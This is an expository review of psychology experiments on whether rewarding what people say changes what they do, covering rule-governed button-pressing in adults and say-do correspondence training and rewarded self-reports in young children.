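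In a fair comparison, one group would earn up to 18 points a cycle for writing "press slowly" and another would earn up to 18 for pressing slowly, with the same partial credit along the way. No group in the 1982 experiment had the second arrangement, but rewarding slow pressing this way would probably work well. In the Army research, Shimoff and Matthews had students press on schedules that rewarded only presses that followed a long enough pause. When the required pause changed, students who had begun with instructions to treat the task as a problem to solve adjusted their pressing. Shimoff and Matthews cautioned that the same students might not have adjusted to a change from a ratio to an interval schedule. The fine on every fiftieth press also produced different pressing speeds where the ordinary payoffs had not.

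So the two schedules failed to produce different pressing speeds partly because of the schedules themselves. In later experiments, Torgrud and Holborn tested shaped statements against payoffs that controlled pressing more strongly, and pressing often followed the payoffs instead of the statements.

The button payoffs also may never have controlled adults' pressing directly. Shimoff, Matthews and Catania (1986), in *Human Operant Performance*, rewarded students for accurate guesses about the two schedules and repeatedly swapped the schedules between the buttons. The students consistently pressed faster on whichever button had the ratio schedule, and kept doing so after the experimenters stopped telling them how good their guesses were. This looks like the sensitivity to the schedules that had been hard to find in 1980.

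The experimenters then put interval schedules on both buttons. Two students slowed down on both, as expected from the payoffs. But when the experimenters withheld points for the first few presses of a turn, these students pressed fast for that turn, although it was still on an interval schedule. They may have been following a rule such as "if the first presses earn nothing, press fast". This would be a sensible way to tell the schedules apart, because on an interval schedule a point may already be waiting at the first press, while on the ratio schedule the first press has only a 1 in 20 chance of earning one. A third student pressed faster on the interval button that gave points less often, the reverse of what animals usually do. Shimoff and colleagues concluded that the students had probably been following rules all along, and that the payoffs had only seemed to control their pressing.

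If that is right, the 1982 contrast between words and payoffs was less clear-cut than it seemed. The payoffs may affect an adult's pressing mainly by leading the person to form a rule about the button. Points for a sentence also lead to a rule, and much faster, because the experimenter rewards the wording itself. That would explain why reinforcing the words worked well. The evidence comes from just three students, all of whom had practiced putting the schedules into words, and people without that practice may rely on rules less.

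### Why a shaped sentence might carry more weight

Catania and colleagues attributed the difference between their groups to how the students came to write the words, through consequences in one group and instructions in the other. In this account, the same two words can have different effects depending on why the student writes them.

One possible reason is Catania's later view that people seldom have rules about their own talk. A student told to write "press slowly" can easily explain the sentence as the experimenter's request, which gives no reason to press slowly. A student whose guesses have drifted toward "press slowly" over many sheets, a point or two at a time, may have no such explanation and may treat the sentence as his or her own opinion about the button. In his slides, Catania also applies the idea outside the laboratory, with a mock recipe for love speech and hate speech that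 tells speakers to include directions about how to behave, but to get the listeners to say them.

A skeptic would explain the results by *demand characteristics*, the cues people in an experiment use to work out what the experimenter wants. A student who gets three points for writing "press slowly" and none for "press fast" has a strong hint that the experimenter wants slow pressing. Perhaps the student presses slowly to oblige, and the written sentence itself has no effect on the pressing.

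The instructed group's results partly answer the objection that students were only trying to please the experimenter. Telling a student to write "press slowly" makes the experimenter's wish at least as plain as shaping does, yet the instructed students often pressed at some other speed. If a wish to please were the whole explanation, instructions should have worked at least as well as shaping.

The reply is less effective against another version of the objection, in which students care more about accurate information than about pleasing the experimenter. The sheet asked how to earn points with each button, and the experimenters called the answers guesses. Full marks for a guess normally mean that it is right, so a student could reasonably conclude that the experimenter, who knows how the equipment works, had confirmed that slow pressing earns points. A student who copied out a dictated sentence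 got no such confirmation. This would explain the difference between the two groups without assuming that shaped words have any special power, although the students whose guesses had reversed had evidence from their own earnings that the marks were misleading.

The two accounts predict different results. If the points work as information, they should lose much of their effect on pressing once the experimenter announces that the scores have nothing to do with how the buttons work. If shaping itself gives the words control, students whose guesses still change under the new scores should keep pressing in line with what they write, even after the announcement. Behavior analysts might still answer that treating the points as information describes the same finding in other terms, since it leaves open why points for a sentence can make a person act on it.

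## 1985 to 1992: which statements govern action, and when payoffs win

The sentences that students wrote in 1982 named an act. "Press slowly" gives a speed, and a student can follow it without knowing anything about the button. People also talk about tasks by explaining how they work, such as by saying that a machine pays after a certain number of plays. In the button experiments, explanations guided pressing less reliably than statements that named an act, even though a person can use an explanation to work out what to do.

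### Saying what to do and saying how it works

Matthews, Catania and Shimoff (1985), in *Effects of Uninstructed Verbal Behavior on Nonverbal Responding*, used the two buttons and the guess sheets again, this time shaping two kinds of sentence. A *performance description* is a statement of what to do, such as "press fast". A *contingency description* is a statement of how the payoff works, for example that a button pays after an unpredictable number of presses, or once an unpredictable time has passed since it last paid.

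When shaping led students to write descriptions of how to press (performance descriptions), they typically pressed that way, even where the schedules ordinarily produce the opposite speeds. Descriptions of how a button paid (contingency descriptions) had mixed effects. Some students pressed faster on a button they had described as paying by number of presses than on one they had described as paying by time, but for others Matthews and colleagues found no relation between the description and the pressing.

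A student who writes that the button works after a random number of presses must still work out how fast to press. More presses bring more points, so the student should press fast if the points are worth the effort. The best speed is harder to work out for the interval button, because fast pressing earns only slightly more than slow pressing, and whether the extra points are worth the effort depends on how much the student minds pressing.

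| What the student writes | Best speed if only points matter | Best speed if rest matters too |
|---|---|---|
| "Press slowly" | The sentence already gives a speed | The sentence already gives a speed |
| It works after a random number of presses | Fast | Fast, if the points repay the effort |
| It works a random time after it last worked | Fast | Slow |

Two students can therefore write the same correct description of the interval button and press it at different speeds without either making a mistake. A student who writes different contingency descriptions for the two buttons and then presses both fast may be ignoring the descriptions or using them to earn points. The pressing looks the same in either case, so some students whose words and pressing seemed unrelated may have been acting on their words.

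A better test would use payoffs that leave less choice about how to press. "A press counts only if you have waited three seconds" also describes a contingency, but anyone who wants points can see that they should wait. If shaping statements like this reliably changed pressing, the problem in 1985 was that the descriptions of payoffs didn't make clear how fast to press. If it didn't, such descriptions would seem to affect action less than instructions do, even when the right action is obvious.

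Other findings suggest that the missing step matters. In the earlier Army research, two students at times described the payoffs correctly while pressing both buttons at much the same speed. The students whom Shimoff and colleagues rewarded for accurate guesses in 1986 did press faster on the ratio button, perhaps because repeated swaps of the schedules had taught them which speed went with which payoff. In *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task* (2020), the psychologist Phil Reed reviewed later research and reported that people who can describe a payoff accurately sometimes respond to it much as animals do and sometimes don't, often because their own rules, the experimenter's rules and the results of responding all interact.

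The 1985 result does less to explain why shaped sentences work. Students who earned points for "press slowly" could infer which speed the experimenter approved of, but those who earned points for "after a random number of presses" could not. A student who wanted to please the experimenter, or who took a high score as confirmation that the guess was correct, would therefore also have followed performance descriptions more closely. On all of these accounts, though, someone hoping to change an act by rewarding talk would do better to reward talk that names the act.

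### A puppet with a preference

Adults have had years of practice in acting on phrases like "press slowly". Catania, Lowe and Horne (1990), in *Nonverbal behavior correlated with the shaped verbal behavior of children*, studied children under six, who have had less. The children pressed windows that showed a star or a tree. Some presses lit a lamp in a column, and the child received a present when the whole column was lit. The star signaled a random-ratio schedule and the tree a random-interval schedule. With only these payoffs to guide them, the children usually did not press fast for the star and slowly for the tree, much like the adults who had pressed two buttons at the same speed.

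Between turns, the child talked with a hand puppet, Garfield the Cat. The experimenters used the puppet to shape what the child said about pressing, toward statements such as "press a lot without stopping" or "press and wait". When the child made the right kind of remark, the puppet responded enthusiastically, and the child could also receive extra presents. The children's pressing sometimes, but not always, changed to match what they had come to say.

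Catania and colleagues suspected that vocabulary was one of the limits, since the puppet can't reinforce talk about waiting or stopping if the child never mentions either. They also pointed to whether the words affect what the child does. A four-year-old might learn that saying "press and wait" delights the puppet, even though the word "wait" has seldom made that child wait for anything. This fits Skinner's view that a rule affects people only because acting on such statements has been rewarded before. It would also explain why shaping what young children say changes their behavior less reliably than it does with students.

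Even so, the partial success is surprising, because giving snacks for talk alone in the preschool experiments usually failed to change what children played with. Garfield's approval, like the snacks, did not depend on what the child actually did. One difference is that the child could act on the words soon after saying them, whereas children who reported on their play had to wait until the next day. Another is that the puppet's phrases were about how to do something the child was about to do anyway, whereas a snack for talking about blocks had to draw a child away from more attractive toys. The experiments differ in many other ways, so neither explanation is secure. A child may also have pressed slowly because Garfield seemed to like the idea.

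Research on still younger children gives some reason to think that speech matters. *Deviations from Animal Standards in Human Schedule Performances Through Self-Generated Verbal Behavior* (Hayes, Dixon and colleagues, 1997) recounts experiments from the 1980s in which children who could not yet talk responded to schedules much as animals do, while older, talking children responded like adults. The children who met Garfield could speak, but their words may not yet have influenced their actions as much as an adult's would. The comparison is only suggestive, because a five-year-old differs from an infant in memory, attention and much else besides speech.

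### When the payoff contradicts the sentence

The strongest laboratory challenge to the 1982 finding came from Torgrud and Holborn (1990), in *The Effects of Verbal Performance Descriptions on Nonverbal Operant Responding*. They asked whether shaped performance descriptions would still govern pressing if the payoffs controlled it more strongly. Under some payoffs, a person would lose points by pressing as described, while under others, speed made no difference to earnings. Pressing often followed the payoffs when they clearly opposed the description, and descriptions had their influence mainly when speed didn't affect earnings. This suggests that the payoffs in the 1982 study had only weak control over pressing.

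A student who obeyed "press slowly" on the ratio button in 1982 gave up about four fifths of what that button could earn, so it is unclear in what sense the payoff was weak. The table compares the two 1982 buttons with two invented payoffs, again taking 100 presses a minute as fast and 20 as slow.

| Payoff | Points per 90-second turn, fast | Points per 90-second turn, slow | Cost of following the wrong sentence |
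|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: pays one press in four, counting only presses after a two-second pause | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1982 ratio button | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 1982 interval button | 8.5 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Invented: pays the same at any speed | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Pressing at the wrong speed loses a similar amount on the ratio button and under the invented payoff in the top row, but the two would feel quite different to the student. On the ratio button, a slow press has the same 1 in 20 chance of earning a point as a fast one, so the student can discover that slowness is a mistake only by comparing whole turns. Under the top row's payoff, a student who presses fast makes 150 presses and gets nothing, and the first long pause is likely to be followed by a point within a few presses. A large payoff can therefore control pressing poorly when people don't readily notice how it depends on speed.

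That distinction limits what the 1982 experiment can show. In that experiment, shaped words outweighed a payoff that, judging by the Army research, seldom controls adults' pressing by itself. This gave no reason to expect shaped words to outweigh a payoff that people readily feel.

A clear payoff also gives people a reason to say one thing and do another. If a student is rewarded for writing "press fast" on the guess sheet but the button pays off only for slow pressing, the student can write "press fast", press slowly and collect both rewards. The sentence is then mainly a mand for points on the sheet. Rewarding it more generously would make the student write it more consistently but might not change the pressing at all.

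Time may matter as well as clarity. According to Hayes and colleagues, Torgrud and Holborn suggested that payoffs may come to control people's behavior after long exposure. If so, a short experiment would make the influence of a shaped statement seem more lasting than it is. A student might follow a rule like "press slowly" for an afternoon but gradually stop following it over several weeks, as they learned how much it reduced their payoffs.

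Supporters of the 1982 account can answer Torgrud and Holborn with an experiment from four years earlier. Shimoff and colleagues concluded in 1986 that pressing can look as though the payoffs control it when the person is really following a rule. For example, a student might write "press fast" on the sheet but silently think "press slowly, that's what works". An observer would think the payoffs had overridden the student's written rule, when the student was following the silent one. On this reading, Torgrud and Holborn showed that the statements people earn points for have limited control over their pressing, but left open how much their private statements control it.

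This answer is hard to prove wrong. If pressing that matches the written sentence counts as control by words, and pressing that departs from it counts as control by other, unwritten words, any result would fit. The answer needs independent evidence of the private rule, such as the fast pressing in 1986 when the first presses of a turn earned nothing.

### Rules and payoffs acting together

Words and payoffs can control behavior at the same time. Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986) instructed people with lights that said "Go Fast" or "Go Slow". In one condition only the first light was on, in another only the second, and in a third the two alternated every minute. People sometimes kept following the instructions even after they had met payoffs that would have produced a different pace without instructions. The experimenters attributed this to the additional consequences that people associate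 with following rules. In their account, a rule adds a source of control without completely displacing the consequences a person has met.

Behavior analysts later used the term "rule-based insensitivity effect" for the tendency of people who are following a rule to respond poorly to other consequences, as when they keep following a rule that is no longer accurate. *The rule-based insensitivity effect* is also the title of a systematic review published in 2020.

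In 1988, LeFrancois, Chase and Joyce trained some undergraduates with a variety of rules and schedules and others with a single rule. Those with the varied training were more likely to adjust when the payoffs changed. A shaped sentence may therefore have less lasting influence on someone who has learned from experience that rules go out of date, though the experiment tested instructions, not shaped sentences.

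### Writing a rule, reading one, or doing neither

The experimenter chose the target sentence in the button experiments, but in ordinary life people often compose their own advice. Irwin Rosenfarb and colleagues (1992) asked one group to form rules, gave those rules to a second group, and did neither with a third. The first two groups were both more likely than the third to come to respond as the schedules favored, so having a rule seemed to help whether people formed it themselves or were given it.

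The 1997 experiment by Hayes and colleagues used the same kind of comparison and shows more clearly what the rules did. Fifteen undergraduates pulled a plunger for points over several days. Each day's session had three parts, each with its own light. In two parts, points depended on the number of pulls, so fast pulling made sense, and one of these parts also had a time limit. In the other part, points depended on a timer, so students could pull slowly. Each part ended after three points, and students went through all three parts five times.

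After each part, three students had 30 seconds to write on a card what they had to do to earn points. They got the card back the next time that part began and could revise it. Nine others each received one writer's cards in the same order, so that each writer had three readers. The last three students answered irrelevant questions such as "what is art?". Three rats pressed a lever on comparable schedules, with a 30-second break at each point where the students handled cards.

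| Writer | Accuracy of the rules | Pulling matched the schedules? | Did the three readers' pulling match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | Accurate for every part | Yes | Yes, all three |
| Student 2 | Never accurate | No | No |
| Student 3 | Accurate mainly for the parts that paid by number of pulls | No | No |

The students who answered irrelevant questions did not adjust to the schedules, and neither did the rats. The readers with poor rules followed them anyway, and their pulling closely resembled that of the student who had written them.

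The readers provide the most informative results in this experiment. Student 1 might have learned to pull well first and then described it accurately, so that writing the rules contributed nothing. That can't explain the success of three readers, who had no part in producing the rules, when the other six failed. If three of the nine readers had succeeded for reasons unrelated to their cards, the chance that they would be exactly the three with accurate cards was 1 in 84. Still, all three had rules written by the same student.

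Hayes and colleagues emphasized that Student 1 was the only writer who consistently corrected rules that had started out wrong. They concluded that people respond well to changing payoffs when they keep revising their instructions to themselves, and that being able to talk is not enough. With three writers, the experiment cannot separate the habit of revising from whatever else made Student 1 good at the task. But the idea helps explain why rules can make people slow to notice a change in the payoffs in some cases and help them respond well in others. The effect may depend on whether people can revise a rule based on the results of following it.

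Shaping a sentence toward a fixed target discourages the kind of correction that helped Student 1. A student in 1982 who noticed that pressing fast earned more, and wrote that down, would have lost points on the guess sheet.

The readers' obedience may also help explain why dictated sentences had a weaker effect in 1982. A card on how to earn points looks like useful information, but a sentence copied out on request does not. This fits the suggestion that the points in 1982 had an effect partly because students took them as a sign that their guesses were right. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different equipment and schedules.

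Some of the apparent insensitivity of human volunteers may be due to short experiments rather than to the rules in people's heads. Researchers had long compared volunteers with the orderly patterns that Ferster and Skinner published in 1957, and had blamed language when people fell short. Those patterns came from roughly 70,000 hours of recording and a quarter of a billion pecks. Each rat in the 1997 experiment collected only about 45 rewards in a session before the schedule changed. With so little exposure, the rats responded much as the people did.

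### Pressing while counting backwards

If adults steer their pressing by talking to themselves, giving them something else to say should change how they press. Reed tested this with students at Swansea University. All of them pressed a computer's space bar for points, and half also counted backwards aloud in sevens from a five-digit number as they pressed. A recording device stood in plain view on the desk, and the experimenter prompted anyone who stopped counting.

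In the first of three experiments, forty students each spent ten minutes on three random-ratio schedules, in which an average of one press in 10, 30 or 60 earned a reward. Each reward was worth 60 points, and one point was deducted for every press. The average net gain was therefore 5 points a press on the richest schedule, 1 point on the middle schedule and zero on the leanest.

| Average presses per reward | Average gain per press | Students who only pressed | Students who also counted |
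|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | Fastest here | Slower than at 30 |
| 30 | 1 point | Slower than at 10 | Fastest here |
| 60 | 0 points | Slowest here | Slower than at 30 |

The students who only pressed slowed down as each press became less profitable. The students who counted pressed fastest on the middle schedule, as animals typically do over such a range of schedules. This pattern was not a way to earn more, because the counting students pressed more slowly on the richest schedule, where extra presses were worth most.

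In the other two experiments, people also behaved like animals. While counting, they pressed faster on interval schedules with shorter waits, and faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules that delivered rewards equally often. Shimoff and Matthews had expected this difference between ratio and interval schedules from their two buttons in 1980, but mostly failed to find it. They suspected that silent instructions were getting in the way, and Reed's result is what we would expect if they were right.

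People and animals tend to respond in bursts, so Reed also separated the presses that begin a burst from those that continue it. The rate of reward mainly affected how readily a burst began. Counting made no difference to that, but it did change the presses within a burst. Reed proposed that people use a fairly mechanical strategy to start responding and a more deliberate one to carry on, and that the deliberate one dominates when nothing else occupies them. If self-instruction is involved, it seems to affect how people keep going more than what gets them started.

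The evidence for self-instruction is indirect, because counting backwards in sevens takes up attention and memory as well as the voice. People need attention and memory to notice how their earnings vary with their speed, so counting could affect their performance without blocking self-instruction. Reed raises both possibilities. A comparison with an equally demanding task that involves no words, such as tracking moving shapes, would help to tell them apart.

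Other evidence conflicts with this. Hayes and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Barnes and Keenan in which a second activity made people less sensitive to schedules. Hayes and colleagues thought their own irrelevant questions had also reduced sensitivity, by keeping students from forming rules. The results may differ partly because the standards of comparison did. Reed asked whether people responded as well-practiced animals do, while Hayes and colleagues asked whether people pulled at the speeds that suited the schedule. Timing may also matter, since the students who considered the nature of art did so between turns and could talk to themselves while pulling.

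Adding Reed's counting task to the 1982 procedure could directly test whether the shaped sentences control pressing. Students whose guesses had been shaped to "press slowly" would count backwards during their next turn at the buttons. If they normally press slowly because they repeat the sentence to themselves, their pressing should drift away from the slow rate while they count and return to it when they stop counting.

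## 1987 to 1990: does the statement add anything to rewarding the deed?

Researchers can test whether people's words affect what they do by stopping them from talking to themselves or, more simply, by training the deed without asking for any words. In 1976, Rogers-Warren and Baer worried that rewarding a true report of sharing with a snack might just reinforce the sharing. Between 1987 and 1990, other researchers tested this by leaving out the statement or by changing who chose it. They also needed a way to tell a child who follows her own words from one whose words and deeds merely happen to agree.

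### What does she do when she says nothing?

Suppose a girl plays with blocks on nine of the ten mornings when she says she will, and also on nine of the ten mornings when she says nothing about them. She probably plays with them because she likes blocks, not because she said she would.

Matthews, Shimoff and Catania (1987), in *Saying and Doing*, proposed judging correspondence from both kinds of morning. Their *contingency space* is a graph of two probabilities, the probability of doing something after saying so and the probability of doing it without saying so. Subtracting one from the other gives a single number, delta-P:

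delta-P = P(doing after saying) − P(doing without saying)

The table gives four invented children.

| Child | Plays after saying so | Plays without saying so | Delta-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes blocks whatever she says | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Plays mainly when she has said she will | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Avoids blocks whatever she says | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Plays mainly when she has not said she will | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

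Counting kept promises doesn't distinguish the girl who likes blocks from the girl who plays mainly when she has said she will, because both keep nine promises out of ten. Matthews and colleagues reserved the term *positive correspondence* for cases where doing is likely after saying and unlikely otherwise. The child with a delta-P of −0.8 shows the reverse, *negative correspondence*.

Psychologists already used the same pair of probabilities to describe control over events. *From helplessness to controllability* explains that an animal can control an outcome only if the outcome is more or less likely when the animal acts than when it doesn't. If an electric shock is equally likely to end whatever the animal does, the animal has no control over it, even if the shock sometimes stops just after the animal moves. In the contingency space for talk, the statement replaces the animal's act and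 the deed replaces the outcome.

Delta-P cannot be calculated for a child who makes a statement every time. In much of the earlier training, an adult asked for a statement before every play period, so there were no days without a statement to compare. Trevor Stokes, Pamela Osnes and David Guevremont criticized the new analysis and used a definition closer to the training procedures. Catania, Shimoff and Matthews (1987), in *Correspondence Between Definitions and Procedures*, replied that such a definition would have to change whenever the procedures improved. They also argued that a single kept promise cannot show correspondence, because correspondence is a pattern across many occasions, including some when the person says nothing.

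A large delta-P still doesn't prove that the words caused the deed. The girl may already want to play with blocks every morning that she says she will. To rule that out, the experimenter has to decide when she speaks. A small number of observations can also mislead. If a girl's true probability of playing is 0.9 whether she speaks or not, ten mornings when she speaks and ten when she doesn't will give a delta-P at least 0.1 above or below zero about two times in three.

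### Rewarding the deed by itself

In 1987 Deacon and Konarski made the comparison needed to address Rogers-Warren and Baer's worry. Twelve adults with intellectual disabilities handled equipment in ways that produced various sights and sounds. Six had say-do training, in which they said what they would do and then did it. The experimenters reinforced the other six for the deed alone.

The two groups did not appear to differ during training. Four people in each group seemed to develop generalized correspondence, meaning that what they did matched what they said even for acts not used in training. This is surprising in the group trained without statements, because nobody had rewarded its members for keeping their word.

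Deacon and Konarski concluded that correspondence training does not necessarily teach people to regulate their behavior with their own words, but they thought rule-governed behavior best explained the changes. These conclusions are compatible because the rule can come from the experimenter instead of the person's own promise.

Luciano, Herruzo and Barnes-Holmes (2001), in *Generalization of Say-Do Correspondence*, point out that experimenters typically tell the child that the token is for doing what the child said, or that there is no token because the child did something else. A child who hears this often enough could form the rule "do what you said and you get a token", and then apply it to a task that had never earned one. Henninger-McMahon (2021), in *Further Refinements and Applications of Say-Do Correspondence Training*, describes a 1983 experiment by Williams and Stokes that made the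 rule explicit. The promise came first, then the rule that you have to do what you say, then the play, and correspondence was high.

The adults who made no statements in 1987 could have formed a simpler rule, such as "do whatever the experimenter is interested in". Both groups would then have been following rules, and neither would have needed a promise. A rule seemed necessary because it is harder to explain why people matched word and deed in new tasks by plain reinforcement of a single act.

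Twelve people are too few to show that stating a plan first doesn't help. Suppose it raised the chance of generalized correspondence from one in two to five in six, a large benefit. With six people in each group, those who stated plans would still do no better than the others in about one experiment in six. The adults had also spent many years following instructions, so they may have had less to gain from stating a plan than a four-year-old would.

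### Removing the child's promise but keeping the adult's prompt

In 1985, Ruth Baer had found that rewarding a girl's statements worked for only twelve days. She next examined which parts of the training mattered. In *On the Functional Role of the Verbalization in Correspondence Training Procedures*, Baer, Detrich and Weninger (1988) worked with six children at a day-care center. As in most earlier experiments, rewarding the children for saying they would play with a toy had little or no effect on their play.

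In their first experiment, an adult always gave a prompt before play and a reward after it. The experiment varied only whether the child also made a statement. Baer and colleagues plotted the results in a contingency space and found that the child's statement had no influence on play with the target toy. In a second experiment, they added a condition in which neither the adult nor the child said anything beforehand.

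| Before play | Play with the target toy |
|---|---|
| Adult prompts, child makes a statement | Higher |
| Adult prompts, child says nothing | Higher, with no clear difference from the row above |
| Neither adult nor child speaks | Much lower |

So words before the deed did matter, but an adult's prompt was enough. Henninger-McMahon compares training without the child's statement to compliance training, in which a child learns to do what someone else says. Baer and colleagues doubted the common view that correspondence training teaches children to regulate themselves.

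This matters to a teacher who hopes children will keep their promises when no adult is watching. If the adult's prompt produces the play, the teacher has to keep prompting, and asking for a promise only adds a step. That teacher would learn more from the missing fourth arrangement, in which a child states a plan without an adult's prompt and then has a chance to carry it out.

The first experiment may also have left little room for the child's statement to make a difference. If the prompt and the reward already led a child to play with the toy on nine days out of ten, a statement could add at most one day, and delta-P could not exceed 0.1. A weaker prompt or a smaller reward would make any effect of the statement easier to detect. This objection would not apply if the children often ignored the prompt, since a promise could then have increased play.

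Supporters of self-instruction could also say that a silent child may still be using words. A child who hears an adult mention the blocks may think "blocks" on the way to the shelf. That is possible, but accepting it means giving up the idea behind say-do training, that having the child say the plan aloud is useful.

### Who chose the words?

Children often do what they say without any training. In everyday life, a child who announces "I'm going to play with the trains" usually goes to the trains. In some experiments, children promised to play with a toy and then ignored it, but the adults had deliberately picked toys that the children seldom used.

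Baer and Detrich (1990), in *Tacting and Manding in Correspondence Training*, compared the two situations. Just before a play period, they asked four children, all aged four, what they would play with. They changed the conditions at different times for different children.

| What the child could say | What earned a reward | Agreement between word and deed |
|---|---|---|
| Any toy | No reward for saying, playing or matching | High |
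| Only a toy from a small set that the child seldom used | No reward for matching | Low |
| A statement followed by play | Matching word and deed | High |

When the children could choose freely, their statements probably described what they already wanted to do. In Skinner's terms, such a statement is close to a tact describing the child's own inclination. Wanting to play with the trains leads the child both to say "trains" and to play with them, so Delta-P would be high even if saying "trains" had no effect on the child's play.

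When the adult restricted the choice, a child who wanted the trains had to name a different toy. The statement then depended on what the adult would accept, so it was closer to a mand. Naming an unpopular toy let the child move on to the play period, where the trains were still available.

This helps explain why the earlier experimenters rarely changed children's play by rewarding talk alone. A child who promised to use an unpopular toy probably did not want to use it. Even if people keep most of their promises in ordinary life, that is therefore poor evidence that getting someone to make a new promise will change what they do.

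The students in 1982 had not chosen their sentences freely either, but eight of them still pressed in line with what they wrote, perhaps because changing how fast you press is easier than giving up a better toy.

### Rewarding children for saying yes

A child's report of what she has done raises a different problem, because the deed is over and the report can only be accurate or inaccurate. Antonio de Freitas Ribeiro (1989) studied how rewards affect that accuracy in four boys and four girls, aged three to five, at a church preschool.

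Each child could play with up to three of six toys, one at a time. The toys were in a cabinet with transparent doors, which the experimenter could lock from a distance to stop a child taking a new toy before putting the last one back. The child then went to another room, where a second experimenter showed a photograph of each toy and asked whether the child had played with it. The photographs let children answer about toys they could not name. The second experimenter didn't know which toys the child had chosen, except in one later phase.

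At first the children got a token for taking part, whatever they said, and traded it for a treat. Six of the eight were accurate about every toy, and the other two made one or two mistakes. Ribeiro then gave a token and approval for each "yes" and nothing for a "no". Later he gave a token and approval for each accurate answer, whether "yes" or "no". The table shows what a child who had played with three toys could earn.

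| The child's answers | Tokens when each "yes" earns one | Tokens when each accurate answer earns one |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate about all six toys | 3 | 6 |
| "Yes" to all six toys | 6 | 3 |

When "yes" earned tokens and the children answered alone, six of them made at least one false claim. The two oldest, Dave and Linda, eventually claimed to have played with all six toys, which the rules made impossible. Three others made false claims but went back to accurate answers within one to three sessions. Of the 51 inaccurate answers in this phase, 49 were claims to have played, so the children were not just becoming careless.

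Bob made no false claims in this phase, but he earned more because he began playing with more toys in each session and so had more true claims to make. Rewarding a truthful child's reports also rewards the deed, until the child learns that a false report earns just as much.

Next, the children answered in groups of four, where each could hear the others and see them collect tokens. Five of the eight now claimed to have played with every toy. Bob was one of those who started making this claim, after Dave told him that he had an important secret to share. Linda urged another girl, Pam, to say that she had played, but Pam kept answering accurately. In a later session, Pam told the experimenter that she never had time to play with all the toys like Linda did.

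When accurate answers earned the tokens, all eight children became accurate again, most of them within two sessions. Linda took longest, making seven unrewarded false claims before she changed. This recovery rules out some other explanations for the false claims. The children had to wait longer before answering in groups, and they had more past sessions to confuse with the current one, but both were still true when their accuracy returned. The experimenter knew the right answers in this phase, which might have encouraged honesty. But the children stayed accurate in a final session, when he no longer knew the answers and they received six tokens before answering.

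Ribeiro attributed much of the spread of false claims to the group setting, because the children could learn from one another what earned tokens. This is plausible, but every child answered alone first and in a group afterwards, so some of those who changed might have done so with more time alone. Bob and John had never made a false claim while answering alone, so they had had no chance to discover that one would earn a token, but watching Dave would have shown them.

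### How a reward detaches a statement from the facts

Skinner described how this can happen outside an experiment. A child loses a coin, says so, and a sympathetic adult gives the child another. Later the child says "I lost my coin" when no coin is missing. The same words that first depended on the loss now depend on the adult's generosity. Skinner called the later statement a distorted tact. It has the form of a description but functions as a request for a coin.

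In Ribeiro's experiment, "Yes, I played with the train" began as a tact, because the answer depended on whether the child had played with it. When every "yes" earned a token, a child who hadn't touched a toy had to say "no" to be accurate but "yes" to earn the token. Rewarding accuracy meant that the true answer earned the token, but it didn't remove the tokens' influence. A child who then told the truth may still have done so partly for the token, and an observer cannot tell this from the words.

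Ribeiro contrasted this account with the psychologist Jean Piaget's view that children naturally tend to lie. The near-perfect answers at the start suggest that young children can report accurately when lying earns nothing extra. They don't show that the children would have been as honest about breaking something, because admitting they had played with a toy carried no risk of punishment.

These results make self-report a poor measure of whether rewarding what people say has changed what they do. If an adult rewards a child for saying that she shared her toys and then asks whether she shared them, the reward favors a yes. The adult needs to watch whether she shares, as Rogers-Warren and Baer did.

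### Words as cause, or words as accompaniment

Two ordinary tendencies can explain most of the findings from the simple toy-play experiments, even if children's words only accompany their play and don't influence it. Children mostly say what they already want to do, which explains the high agreement when they chose their own statements in 1990. They also often do what adults ask and reward, which explains why the promise made no difference in 1988. Neither tendency gives a child much reason to play with an unpopular toy after earning a snack just for mentioning it.

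This explanation fits the button experiment less well, because the points for a sentence never depended on the pressing, and the pressing reversed when the opposite sentences began to earn points. The 1988 result does give a skeptic some support, since the points on the guess sheet may have prompted the students much as the adult's request prompted the children. But that would still not explain why dictated sentences, an equally plain prompt, had a weaker effect.

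The best evidence that children's words can cause their deeds comes from tasks in which the right deed depends on what the child said. Luciano and colleagues asked preschoolers whether they would touch the top, middle or bottom figure on a panel. The children then touched a figure in another room and earned a reward if it was the one they had named. Reinforcing a single deed cannot explain matching when a child names different figures on different occasions. A child could always name and touch the middle figure, but that habit would not help in the later tests, which involved shelves, objects on the floor and colored doors.

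After the initial training, some of the children kept stating their plans aloud, while others used symbols on paper. Those who used symbols did better on their first attempts at matching word and deed in the new tasks. Luciano and colleagues suggested that statements made this way still had some influence in the room where the child acted. That fits the idea that statements guide action, but a symbol can also act simply as a reminder, like the snack that earlier experimenters put in a child's cup.

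Children can also learn to break their word on cue. DiCola and Clayton describe a 2011 experiment by Hernández-López and colleagues in which one kind of signal meant the child should do as promised and another meant the child should do something else. The children carried both skills over to acts they had never practiced. To do something else, they had to take account of what they had said. The skill may be hard to teach, though. DiCola and Clayton tried a similar procedure with five autistic children, using unfamiliar shapes as signals. Two never got past the preliminary training, and the overall results were mixed.

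Even then, a child might be remembering the choice rather than the sentence. An experiment summarized in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* comes closer to separating the two. People made a promise, then repeated either the promise or random numbers before acting. Repeating the promise helped them learn faster and carry the skill into new settings when they were praised for keeping it, but repeating random numbers helped instead when they were praised for breaking it.

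Repeating the promise helped only when the rewarded act was the promised one, as we would expect if the words themselves made that act more likely. If repetition merely helped people remember their choice, it should also have helped when they had to do something else, since they still needed to remember what they had promised. But the request to repeat the promise might also have seemed like a hint to carry it out, as the adult's prompt may have in 1988.

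## Since 1992: reinforcing talk in classrooms and therapy

By 1990, researchers had reason to doubt that a child's promise added much to an adult's prompt and reward. Lloyd (2002), in *A review of correspondence training*, reported that research on correspondence training almost stopped after 1992. Consistent with this, 123 of the 220 separate tests in Henninger-McMahon's 2021 review of the method date from the 1980s.

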